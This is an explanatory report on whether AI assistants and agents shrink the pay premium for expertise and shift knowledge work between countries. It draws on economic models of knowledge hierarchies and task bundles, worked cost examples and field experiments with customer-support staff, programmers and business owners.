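# Does AI assistance lower the value of expertise and change which countries do knowledge work?

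## What expertise is paid for and how work moves abroad

Knowledge work produces information, such as computer code, accounts, legal drafts and answers to customers' questions. People with scarce skills earn more for doing it, and firms in rich countries have long moved some of it to places where wages are lower. Generative AI is software that produces text, code and images on request. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have been trying to work out whether such software makes expertise less valuable and whether it changes which countries do knowledge work.

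### What an expert's extra pay buys

The labour economist David Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires, such as taking vital signs or coding an app. Expertise earns extra pay only if the task serves a goal that somebody will pay for and few people can do it. Autor compares crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who both keep vehicles and people from colliding. In the United States, median earnings are $36,370 a year for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers, according to *Expertise*, lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026). Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but hardly any crossing guards could do the reverse, because a controller's job takes years of education and apprenticeship. The difference in pay is an *expertise premium*, the extra pay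 a worker earns for scarce, valued skill or knowledge, compared with someone without it in the same line of work.

Part of that extra pay comes with years in an occupation. Economists measure this part, the *experience premium*, as the wage gap between experienced and entry-level workers. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis calculated it for 205 American occupations and found a median of 40 percent. The premium is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers, which means an experienced lawyer earns more than twice what a new one does.

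The new lawyer has plenty of *codified knowledge*, which people have written down and can teach from texts or procedures. Statutes and cake recipes are examples. The new lawyer lacks *tacit knowledge*, which comes with practice and which people cannot fully put into words. Autor's examples are riding a bicycle and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. In a law firm, it might be a sense of which clause the other side will fight over.

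Economists disagree about whether AI handles codified or tacit knowledge better. Davis suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) interprets its employment data similarly, saying that generative AI is good at applying what is already in text but that experience is harder to replicate. By contrast, Autor argues that AI picks up tacit knowledge remarkably well because it learns from examples, whereas older software could only follow explicit rules. These views may both be partly right, since documents capture some tacit skills, such as how to write a good brief, but not others. If AI supplies only textbook knowledge, experienced workers keep their advantage over beginners and may even extend it, but if it also supplies judgment, the wage premium for experience is at risk.

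### Moving work abroad, and giving it to machines

*Offshoring* means moving work to another country, either to a supplier or to the firm's own office there. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes the classic case of a multinational that puts its call centres in the Philippines or India and keeps its research labs in the United States. The usual motive is *labour arbitrage*, which means getting similar output where wages are lower and keeping the difference. Either can happen without the other. A New York insurer that moves its claims processing to Ohio to save on wages practises labour arbitrage without offshoring, and a bank that opens a Zurich office to be near its clients offshores work without saving on wages.

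AI adds another way to get the work done, either as an assistant or as an agent. An *AI assistant* makes suggestions or drafts while a person does the task and is responsible for the result. For example, an email program may offer to finish a sentence. GitHub Copilot proposes lines or whole functions of code as a programmer types, and the programmer decides what to keep. An *AI agent* carries out a whole task by itself and returns the result. For example, a traveller might ask for a week in Lisbon on a fixed budget and get a complete itinerary.

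Much of the best evidence comes from the years when AI assistants, rather than agents, were the norm. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational firms as they adopted Copilot, but their data end in June 2025. They warn that agents could replace more work than assistants did, including work done by more senior staff.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

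People who argue about AI and work often treat three claims as one: that AI narrows gaps in performance, that it narrows gaps in pay, and that it moves work between countries.

There is good experimental support for *levelling*, the narrowing of the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI. In a customer-support rollout, an AI assistant raised output by about a third among novices and barely at all among the most experienced workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared how adults with more and less schooling performed on a business problem, using 1,174 participants in Argentina. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With an AI assistant, the lead was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Levelling may not last as the technology improves. In a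 theoretical model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), better automation often reduces inequality at first and then increases it.

Such results do not imply that AI will reduce economic inequality, although Lichtinger observes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that many readers have taken them as evidence that it will. The Argentine experiment gives a small example of why. For fairness, Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, and paid each third of the ranking a fixed amount. The average payout was therefore the same in every group, regardless of how the gap in scores changed. Employers use other rules, but there too a change in what people can produce affects their pay only through whatever sets that pay.

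Labour markets pay for expertise largely because it is scarce. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that each worker must be able to do, some needing more expertise than others. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what remains, so they enter the occupation and its wages fall. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify, and wages rise.

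Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States, leaving the accounting clerks with problem-solving and the inventory clerks with counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. There are now many more drivers, at lower relative wages, though ride-hailing apps spread in the same period and must explain some of this change.

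So the expertise premium could shrink with levelling, or grow if AI removes the routine part of a job and leaves the part that only experts can do. Weaker workers may not be the ones who benefit, even though beginners gain the most from AI in the experiments. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut the hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 percent at firms where a scheduled contract review prompted adoption. Hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear fall.

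Direct evidence on pay is mixed. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official earnings records. Workers reported that the tools made them more productive, but the study ruled out any effect on earnings larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. In the United States, graduates' pay advantage over non-graduates shrank between 2022 and 2026. A paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) attributes about 28 percent of the drop to *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. However, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 39-country study by Klein Teeselink and Carey in which pay rose slightly for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

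AI assistance could increase or reduce the work that firms send abroad. It might help an engineer in Bangalore with language, or with finding her way around a codebase written by colleagues in Seattle, and so make her a closer substitute for them. But firms tend to send abroad the work that they can specify in advance, which may be the easiest to automate. Raymond and Dillon described both possibilities and then looked at hiring in India, where about 58 percent of the firms they studied already employed technical staff. They found no shift towards hiring there, but their estimate is so imprecise that Indian hiring could have fallen or risen by a third.

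### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the costs interact. A firm's own expert costs $80 an hour and needs 10 hours to do a task, plus 1 hour of checking. An offshore worker costs $20 an hour and needs 14 hours, and the firm's expert spends another 3 hours checking and repairing the result. An AI assistant shortens the work in both places. An AI agent does the whole task for $20, but somebody still has to check it.

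| Who does the task | Production | Checking | Total | Checking as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore expert | 10 h × $80 = $800 | 1 h × $80 = $80 | $880 | 9% |
| Offshore worker | 14 h × $20 = $280 | 3 h × $80 = $240 | $520 | 46% |
| Onshore expert with AI assistant | 6 h × $80 = $480 | 1 h × $80 = $80 | $560 | 14% |
| Offshore worker with AI assistant | 8 h × $20 = $160 | 2 h × $80 = $160 | $320 | 50% |
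| AI agent, onshore checker | $20 | 3 h × $80 = $240 | $260 | 92% |
| AI agent, offshore checker | $20 | 3 h × $30 = $90 | $110 | 82% |

Offshoring saves the firm $360 per task before AI and $240 with the assistant. The saving shrinks even though the assistant cuts production time by 6 hours for the offshore worker and only 4 for the expert. The offshore worker is lower-paid, so her 6 hours are worth $120, while the expert's 4 are worth $320. The assistant therefore narrows the gap between the two workers but weakens the reason to offshore, at least in dollars. As a proportion of the onshore bill, the saving barely changes (41 percent before, 43 percent after), so a firm that offshores at scale might carry on as before. A firm with fixed costs for each task it sends abroad, such as handover meetings or security reviews, would have less to cover them with.

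With the agent, the task costs $260, which is $60 less than using the offshore worker with her assistant, and the firm can bring it home without hiring anybody to do it. But $240 of that pays for the expert's three hours of checking, so the obvious next saving is to move the checking abroad. An equally able checker there at $30 an hour brings the total down to $110, and the work goes offshore again, to a different and better-paid person.

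The saving depends on the checker abroad being equally able. Suppose each missed error costs the firm $5,000 (also an invented figure). If the checker abroad misses three more errors in every hundred tasks, those errors cost an average of $150 per task, which cancels what the firm saved by moving the checking. The same arithmetic applies to a checker at home whose skills have slipped.

### Who can check

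Measured costs follow a similar pattern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, worth $361 at median wages, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, worth $86. GPT-5 produced its attempts for about 1/474 of the expert's cost. The full cost also includes the expert's review and redoing the task whenever the model's version was not better than the expert's, which was 61 percent of the time. With these included, trying GPT-5 first was only 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert alone. With the older GPT-4o, trying the model first cost more than using the expert alone.

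Models have improved a great deal since, but in this calculation a better model reduces only the cost of redoing failed work. With a model that never failed, the total would still be about $87, including $86 for review. The calculation leaves out the review that a human's work would normally get, which makes AI look worse than it should. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes AI look better than it should.

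Producing the work now costs very little. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system built on the GLM 5.2 model on the same 220 tasks. They valued its output at an average of $74.19 per task, or $72.27 after subtracting the roughly $2 it cost to run. These figures don't include the cost of having a person check the output before it is used.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so verification becomes the limit on how much useful work AI can do. They expect AI systems that check other AI systems to give false confidence, because the systems miss some of the same errors. That is a strong assumption, and much of the theory would weaken if automated checking became reliable.

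The theory does, however, identify the quantity that matters in the worked example, which is *checking capacity*, the supply of people and methods able to tell whether work is right and fix it if not. As knowledge work gets cheaper to produce, its cost and risk come to depend on who has that capacity and where they live. The supply can also shrink, because experts usually learned to check by doing routine work first, and AI now does much of that work. *Skill loss* means becoming less able to do something unaided after relying on a tool, or never learning to do it at all. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to find the way across town without it.

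No single kind of evidence answers all of this section's questions. Economic models predict how pay and trade would change under stated assumptions. Experiments can isolate AI's effect on output, errors and learning, but they usually last hours or months and keep wages fixed. Payroll records and prices on freelance platforms show what employers and clients actually pay, but many things besides AI affect those amounts. The history of IT offshoring covers decades but concerns a different technology. The accounts and headcounts of offshore suppliers since 2023 are the most direct evidence of whether work is moving now.

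## What economic models predict

Experts have limited time, so firms have junior staff handle the ordinary cases and pass up the ones they can't solve. A law partner, for example, works mostly on the difficult clauses in a contract. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modeled this arrangement as a *knowledge hierarchy*, and economists have since used the model to study both offshoring and AI.

### Workers, solvers and questions

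*Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) uses a version in which every job contains one problem. The problem's difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A person's knowledge is also a number between 0 and 1, and she can solve any problem up to that difficulty, so someone with knowledge of 0.5 solves half the problems she meets. Each solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing.

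A worker who gets stuck asks a *solver*, who knows more. Answering takes the solver a fraction *h* of the time that the worker spends on a whole job, even if it turns out that the solver doesn't know either. A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of her jobs. She therefore uses up *h*(1 − *z*) of the solver's time, and a fully occupied solver can support *n* workers, where

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

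If the solver has knowledge *s*, the team completes a share *s* of its jobs and produces *n* × *s*.

Workers with knowledge of 0.5 get stuck half the time. With *h* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.9, the solver can support 8 of them, and the team produces 7.2. If an AI assistant raises the workers' knowledge to 0.75, they get stuck half as often, so the solver can support 16 and output doubles to 14.4.

How the team divides that output depends on wages. If workers each earn what they could produce alone, *z*, the solver keeps *n*(*s* − *z*), which falls from 3.2 to 2.4. The solver has twice as many workers but makes 0.15 on each instead of 0.40, because the workers now know nearly as much as she does.

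AI could also help the solver directly, for instance by summarising each case before it reaches her. If it halves the time she spends on each question and doesn't change what the workers know, the team again grows to 16 and output again doubles, but this time the solver's income doubles too.

| | Team size | Output | Pay per worker | Solver's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 7.2 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
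| AI raises workers' knowledge to 0.75 | 16 | 14.4 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| AI halves the time per question | 16 | 14.4 | 0.50 | 6.4 |

The same gain in output can come with a smaller or larger expertise premium. The premium falls if AI gives workers the expert's knowledge and rises if AI lets each expert help more workers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) uses easier communication to explain why, from the late 1980s, American wage inequality grew markedly in the top half of the distribution and shrank slightly in the bottom half. In its account, experts could answer more questions, so they earned more, and it mattered less how much the people asking them knew.

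The team's output doubles, but the team also grows from 9 people to 17, so output per person rises only from 0.80 to 0.85, or about 6 percent. The bigger change is that the economy needs half as many solvers per worker, and much of the overall effect depends on what the solvers who are no longer needed do next.

The example also holds wages at what workers could earn alone, so it is not a full equilibrium. At those wages, a solver would earn the most (3.6) with workers who know nothing, so firms would compete for such workers and push up their pay. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that when solvers can answer questions quickly enough for everybody to work in a team, everybody earns more than they could alone. If knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population and *h* is still 0.25, the wage formula of Antràs and colleagues gives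 a worker with knowledge of 0.5 about 0.79, well above the 0.50 in the table. The example therefore shows the direction of AI's effect on the solver's income, but it is not a reliable estimate of the size.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that a worker always knows when she is stuck, so the solver never has to check the answers that workers don't ask about. But an AI assistant may give a worker a wrong answer that she can't tell from a right one. Suppose the solver now has to check every answer that workers produce with AI. If each check takes a third as long as answering a question, checking uses up all the time that the assistant saved, and the team goes back to 8 workers and 7.2 units of output.

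### Teams that cross borders

Antràs and colleagues put two countries in the model. Knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the North and from 0 to a lower maximum in the South. They compare the two countries as closed economies with a world in which a solver can answer a question from abroad as easily as one from nearby.

Once borders open, northern solvers lead teams of southern workers. If answering questions takes little of a solver's time and the South's highest knowledge level is low, everybody in the South works for the North's least knowledgeable solvers. If answering takes more time or the South's highest knowledge level is high, the South keeps some solvers of its own. They supervise its least knowledgeable workers, while its better workers join the teams of the best northern solvers. With *h* at 0.25, the South starts to keep solvers once its most knowledgeable people can solve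 about 73 percent of problems.

Every southern worker has a better solver than before. This raises the return to knowing a little more, so pay gaps among southern workers widen. Southern solvers do less well. Some become workers in northern teams, and the rest lead smaller teams than they used to.

In the North, some workers in the middle of the knowledge range become solvers, because there are now southern workers who need answers. Among those who remain workers, the most knowledgeable get better solvers and the least knowledgeable get worse ones. The effect on pay at the bottom depends on how long questions take to answer and on the highest level of knowledge in the South. When questions take little time to answer and that level is low, the least knowledgeable northerners lose and the least knowledgeable southerners gain. When questions take a long time and the level is high, the reverse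 happens. Total production rises, as does consumption in both countries, but some low-skilled people always lose.

The paper is from 2006 and does not model AI, but an AI assistant could plausibly change both parameters. Better translation and summaries would make questions from abroad easier to handle, so more southerners would join northern teams. Levelling would instead raise the South's knowledge ceiling, which in this model reduces the share of southerners who work for northern solvers. That share approaches zero as the two populations become equally knowledgeable.

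This prediction is the opposite of what many people expect from levelling, because the model leaves out labour arbitrage. In the model, once teams can cross borders, equal knowledge earns equal pay everywhere, so countries can trade only on differences in knowledge. Real firms also move work to countries where equally able people earn less. The model also has only two layers, so it omits the middle managers who matter in the history of offshoring.

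### AI that advises and AI that works alone

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the one-country model. Firms rent computing power to run as many copies of the AI as they can pay for, and every copy has the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs point out that this differs from opening a border, because a large foreign population contains people with varied experience, while AI supplies a huge number of identical workers.

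They compare AI that can only answer workers' questions with AI that can also do the work itself, either under a human solver or alone. These correspond roughly to AI assistants and AI agents. In both cases, they assume more than enough computing power to pair AI with every human, but not enough to pursue every production opportunity.

In their illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, *h* is 0.5, and AI can solve either 42.5 percent of problems (worker level) or 85 percent (solver level). Solving their equations with these values gives the following pay, in units of output.

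| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Assistant, worker level | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Assistant, solver level | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Agent, worker level | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Agent, solver level | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The assistant helps the least knowledgeable workers most because it answers their questions and can't take their jobs. It is useless without someone to advise, so the price of computing power falls to zero and the workers keep the whole benefit. The most knowledgeable people gain little from the assistant, which competes with them as a source of advice. They prefer agents, which give them a cheap workforce for routine work.

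A worker-level agent hurts the least knowledgeable people by competing with them for routine work and by drawing the best solvers away to supervise agents, which leaves human workers with weaker solvers. Ide and Talamàs see a sign of this in research by Beane and Anthony on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the juniors. In a real bank the juniors would also learn less, but this model treats each person's knowledge as fixed, so firms can never run short of solvers by hiring fewer beginners. Models of apprenticeship drop the assumption of fixed knowledge.

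A good enough agent helps the people who know least because it can answer their questions, even though it also competes with them. The only people who always lose are those who know exactly as much as the agent. With the solver-level agent in the table, their pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85. Agents also produce more in total than assistants, which leave some computing power unused. A government that allowed only assistants would therefore lower inequality but also reduce output.

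One of the model's predictions doesn't match actual prices. In the model, some AI agents work alone, and competition for computing power raises the rent of an agent to the full value of what it produces that way. But Zeinali and colleagues valued an AI system's output at about $74 per task, and it cost about $2 to run. Either computing power is far more plentiful than the model assumes, or the output is worth much less than $74 until someone has checked it, or both.

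Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, considers what happens if computing power becomes so plentiful that it is free. With expert-level assistants, wage gaps shrink because everyone works with the same excellent adviser. With agents, people who know less than the AI drop out of work, and once the AI surpasses nearly everyone, humans have nothing left to contribute. Garicano labels this outcome "Full dystopia (or utopia?)" on his slide. As computing gets cheaper, it therefore matters more whether firms use AI as an assistant or as an agent.

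### Where the computing power sits

The same AI system can be at worker level in one country and at solver level in another. Ide and Talamàs make this point about rich and developing economies, and the formulas of Antràs and colleagues can be used to calculate example thresholds. With *h* at 0.25 and closed borders, a northerner needs knowledge of about 0.88 to become a solver. In a South where the most knowledgeable people reach 0.70, the threshold is about 0.60. An AI agent with knowledge of 0.65 would therefore do routine work in the North and push people into problem-solving, while in the South it would solve problems and push people into routine work.

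A companion paper, *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025), lets the two economies trade. Before AI, the rich country exports problem-solving and the poorer one exports routine knowledge work. The paper then adds AI agents and assumes that all the computing power is in the rich country.

Basic AI agents give the rich country a huge routine workforce, which needs people to solve the problems it can't. The rich country therefore exports less problem-solving on net, and may become a net importer. In the poorer country, according to IESE Insight, the most capable people move up from routine work into problem-solving. An engineer in Manila who used to answer support tickets for a Chicago firm might now supervise the agents that answer them.

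Sophisticated agents instead give the rich country an enormous supply of solvers. It exports more problem-solving and demands more routine work from abroad for those solvers to support. Ide and Talamàs (2025) summarize this in conference slides as less offshoring if AI is basic and more if it is sophisticated. The increase in offshoring is surprising because an agent that can solve the hard problems can presumably do the routine work too. It depends on computing power being scarce enough that human workers are still worth hiring. The paper's figures are simulations, and the published *Replication Code* (2025) uses no outside data, so the figures are not estimates for any actual pair of countries.

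The assumption that all computing power is in the rich country is not literally true. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) identified 1,246 firms that produce AI across 32 economies, many of which specialise largely in computing power. China and the United States are the biggest markets for AI production. A count of firms doesn't measure capacity, so most of the machines could still be in a few places. But China doesn't fit easily into a model in which one rich region owns the machines and a poorer region rents time on them.

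If the poorer country hosted agents too, some of the problem-solving it imports in the model would happen domestically. Trade would then probably change less than Ide and Talamas predict. Wages should depend less than trade does on where the machines are, as long as firms can rent agents across borders.

Location matters more for regulation. Ide and Talamas find that a worldwide limit on AI autonomy shifts AI's benefits towards lower-skilled workers. A ban on autonomous AI only in the emerging economy does little for lower-skilled workers and harms that economy's most knowledgeable people. This is probably because agents abroad still compete with its routine workers through trade, while its own experts can no longer lead teams of agents.

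Ide and Talamàs conclude in their slides that only countries with computing power can meaningfully regulate AI autonomy. Many economies have some computing power, so more governments may be able to influence it than the model allows. A country with little computing power would still achieve little by regulating alone, because firms could run the same agents elsewhere.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

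The hierarchy models treat a job as a single problem that somebody either solves or doesn't. Autor and Thompson treat it as a bundle of tasks that every worker must be able to do, so the hardest task left to humans determines who can enter the occupation. They use this to explain why pay rose for accounting clerks, who lost their easier tasks to computers, and fell for inventory clerks, who lost their harder ones.

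Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each job, they counted a task as more expert if its description contained uncommon words that belong to a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Relative to other occupations, wages fell and employment grew where automation had removed expert tasks, while wages rose and employment shrank where it had removed inexpert ones.

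They also separated the difficulty of tasks from their number. Employment rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them, much as it would if demand for their work had changed. This complicates the example of the accounting clerks. As Autor and Thompson acknowledge, an occupation like theirs might shrink because each clerk can now do more and firms don't need enough extra bookkeeping to keep them all employed.

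In programming, the theory's prediction depends on who checks the code that AI writes. If every programmer must be able to tell whether the code is right, checking becomes the hardest remaining task, so entry stays as difficult as before and pay doesn't fall. But if a firm can give all the checking to one specialist, her colleagues need much less expertise and their pay should fall. The occupation then splits into something like the workers and solvers of the knowledge hierarchy, and it is no longer true that everyone does every task, as the theory assumes.

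Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model AI as lowering the skill that a task requires, without removing the task. Lower-skill workers can then compete for jobs that used to be closed to them, and inequality falls. Learning to use AI is hardest for these workers, which reduces the fall in inequality but doesn't cancel it. In both this model and Autor and Thompson's, more people can enter a job when its tasks become easier. The two models' predictions could differ for a job in which AI takes over only the simple parts, because Autor and Thompson expect experts to gain in that case.

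### What data could contradict

Ide and Talamàs predict that AI which only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most. GitHub Copilot is one of their examples of such AI, so junior programmers should have gained from it relative to senior ones. Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced junior hiring points the other way. It doesn't clearly refute the prediction, though, because the model has no unemployment and so its prediction is about pay. Firms may also have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI agents to arrive soon.

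After ChatGPT's launch, job postings for entry-level office work fell and postings for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs infer that firms see generative AI as a basic agent more than as an assistant. They may be right, but if economists treat levelling as a sign of assistants and displacement as a sign of agents, no result can count against the theory. A fair test would classify the software before looking at wages. In IESE's *Is AI already transforming the economy?* (2026), Talamàs considers it too early to say what AI is doing to the labour market, because studies of junior workers conflict.

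Data from inside firms could test the basic hierarchy model. If AI makes workers more knowledgeable, each senior person should be able to support more juniors, and the pay gap between them should narrow. If teams stay the same size after a firm adopts an AI assistant, checking its output may have used up the time it saved.

The two-country model of Ide and Talamas implies that, as AI improves from worker level to solver level, the poorer country will first lose offshored routine work and then regain it. If suppliers in India and the Philippines keep losing routine work after agents can do a solver's job, the model is wrong about sophisticated AI, most likely because computing power is cheaper than it assumes. If levelling closed the gap in ability between countries and offshoring still grew, that would count against the model of Antràs and colleagues. It would suggest that firms go abroad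 mainly for lower wages, which is the reason most of them give.

Autor and Thompson's prediction is the easiest to check because it requires only data on pay and employment by occupation. If AI takes over the hardest part of translation, translators' pay should fall relative to pay in other occupations, but more people should work as translators. If both pay and the number of translators fall, clients are probably buying less human translation, and the lower barrier to entry has had little effect.

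## Experiments on who gains most from AI assistance

The hierarchy models show what would happen if AI gave weaker workers an expert's knowledge, and experiments can test whether those workers catch up. Researchers give some people an AI tool and compare their output with that of people without it. Most published experiments tested AI assistants from 2020 to 2025. Weaker workers gained more than stronger ones in most of the experiments, but stronger workers gained more in several.

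### A support desk in the Philippines

The most detailed workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89 percent of the support staff worked in other countries, mainly the Philippines. Some were employed by the company and others by outsourcing suppliers, but they all did much the same job because each chat went to whoever was free.

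A vendor built the assistant on a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The vendor trained the assistant on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

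Workers needed a three-hour training session before using the assistant. Only two people gave these sessions and the company had a limited number of licences, so colleagues on the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after they got the assistant with the change over the same period among workers without it. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison. However, the 22 users in an August 2020 pilot were chosen at random, and they improved by a similar amount relative to their colleagues.

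Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, or 0.30 more on a base of 1.97. The gain was about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced workers, and 36 percent among the fifth of workers who had performed worst before. The top fifth resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Recruits who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a rate that other recruits took eight to ten months to reach.

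In this job, the assistant replaced about half a year of experience. That could shrink the pay premium for experience, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that bonuses for speed and successful resolutions typically made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, so faster workers may have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets.

The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening chats by about 14 percent. It shortened them by about 10 percent on common questions about payroll and accounts, which even new workers could usually answer, and by 11 percent on the rarest problems, where it had few past chats to learn from. So the assistant helped most with problems that had come up often enough for it to learn from but that workers often couldn't solve on their own.

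The AI assistant also improved the workers' English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Gemini, a Google language model, to grade chats on two five-point scales, one for how easy they were to understand and one for how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written them. Filipino workers often wished customers a blessed day, for example, which is correct English but unusual in the United States. Scores were already high before workers had the assistant, mostly between about 4.3 and 4.7. They rose in both countries once workers had it, and more in the Philippines than in the United States.

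The assistant thus reduced one difference that an American customer might notice between a worker in Manila and one in Nevada. But this company had already sent most of the work abroad, to people who wrote good English. Better fluency might matter more for countries where fewer people write English well, and those countries could then compete with the Philippines for the same contracts. The study has no data on such countries.

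### Writing, problem-solving and code

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. A quality gain of that size would typically move an average writer from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. People who wrote less well without ChatGPT gained more from it.

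Participants in such studies tend to have similar jobs or schooling. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited adults aged 25 to 45 from the general population of Argentina. Their experiment ran from September to November 2025 with an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The better-educated group had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after high school, and the other group had completed less than half, if any. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, looked through several sources of information, and replied with a diagnosis and a solution.

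The assistant closed most of the gap between the two groups, raising scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less-educated group and by 0.834 in the better-educated group. Access to AI mattered more than education in this task, since less-educated people with the assistant scored, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations higher than better-educated people without it. The task took about 20 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular firm or profession, so it left out much of what employers pay experts for. The chat logs show that better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why some of the education gap remained.

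Programming requires more specialised knowledge. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it was mainly an autocomplete tool. They counted *pull requests*, pieces of code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

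| Company | Trial period | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mainly United States | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture, Southeast Asia | Jul – Dec 2023 | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

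These figures are for developers who took up Copilot because the trial gave them access. Roughly a third of those given access never tried it. The combined estimate is positive but imprecise. The Accenture trial is too small to show whether developers in Southeast Asia gain more or less than developers in the United States. A second trial at Accenture ended early when the company laid off 42 percent of the participants. Including its incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

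The evidence that Copilot helped junior developers more comes only from Microsoft. Developers with less time at the company submitted 39 percent more pull requests with Copilot, against 13 percent more for longer-serving developers. But even if Copilot helped both groups equally, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The difference is clearer among everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. Pull requests rose by 15 percent among newer staff and fell by 5 percent among longer-serving staff. Part of this difference arose because newer staff were more willing to try Copilot, so Cui and colleagues can't tell how much more newer staff gained from using it.

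### Where stronger workers gained more

In 2023, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that used GPT-4. The mentor had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. According to Cruces and colleagues, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained, while those whose businesses were struggling ended up worse off. The owners chose which advice to follow, and bad choices cost them money. Cruces and colleagues also cite a university debating competition in which more able participants gained more from AI.

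The evidence on which programmers gain most from AI is mixed. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. They applied it to code posted publicly on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between 2019 and 2024. The classifier can't identify which model wrote a function, so the results combine Copilot, ChatGPT and other tools.

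By December 2024, AI was writing about 30 percent of Python functions in the United States, 24 percent in Germany, 23 percent in France, 22 percent in India, 15 percent in Russia and 12 percent in China. India had started late but caught up quickly from 2023. The Chinese figure is uncertain because many programmers there use Gitee rather than GitHub.

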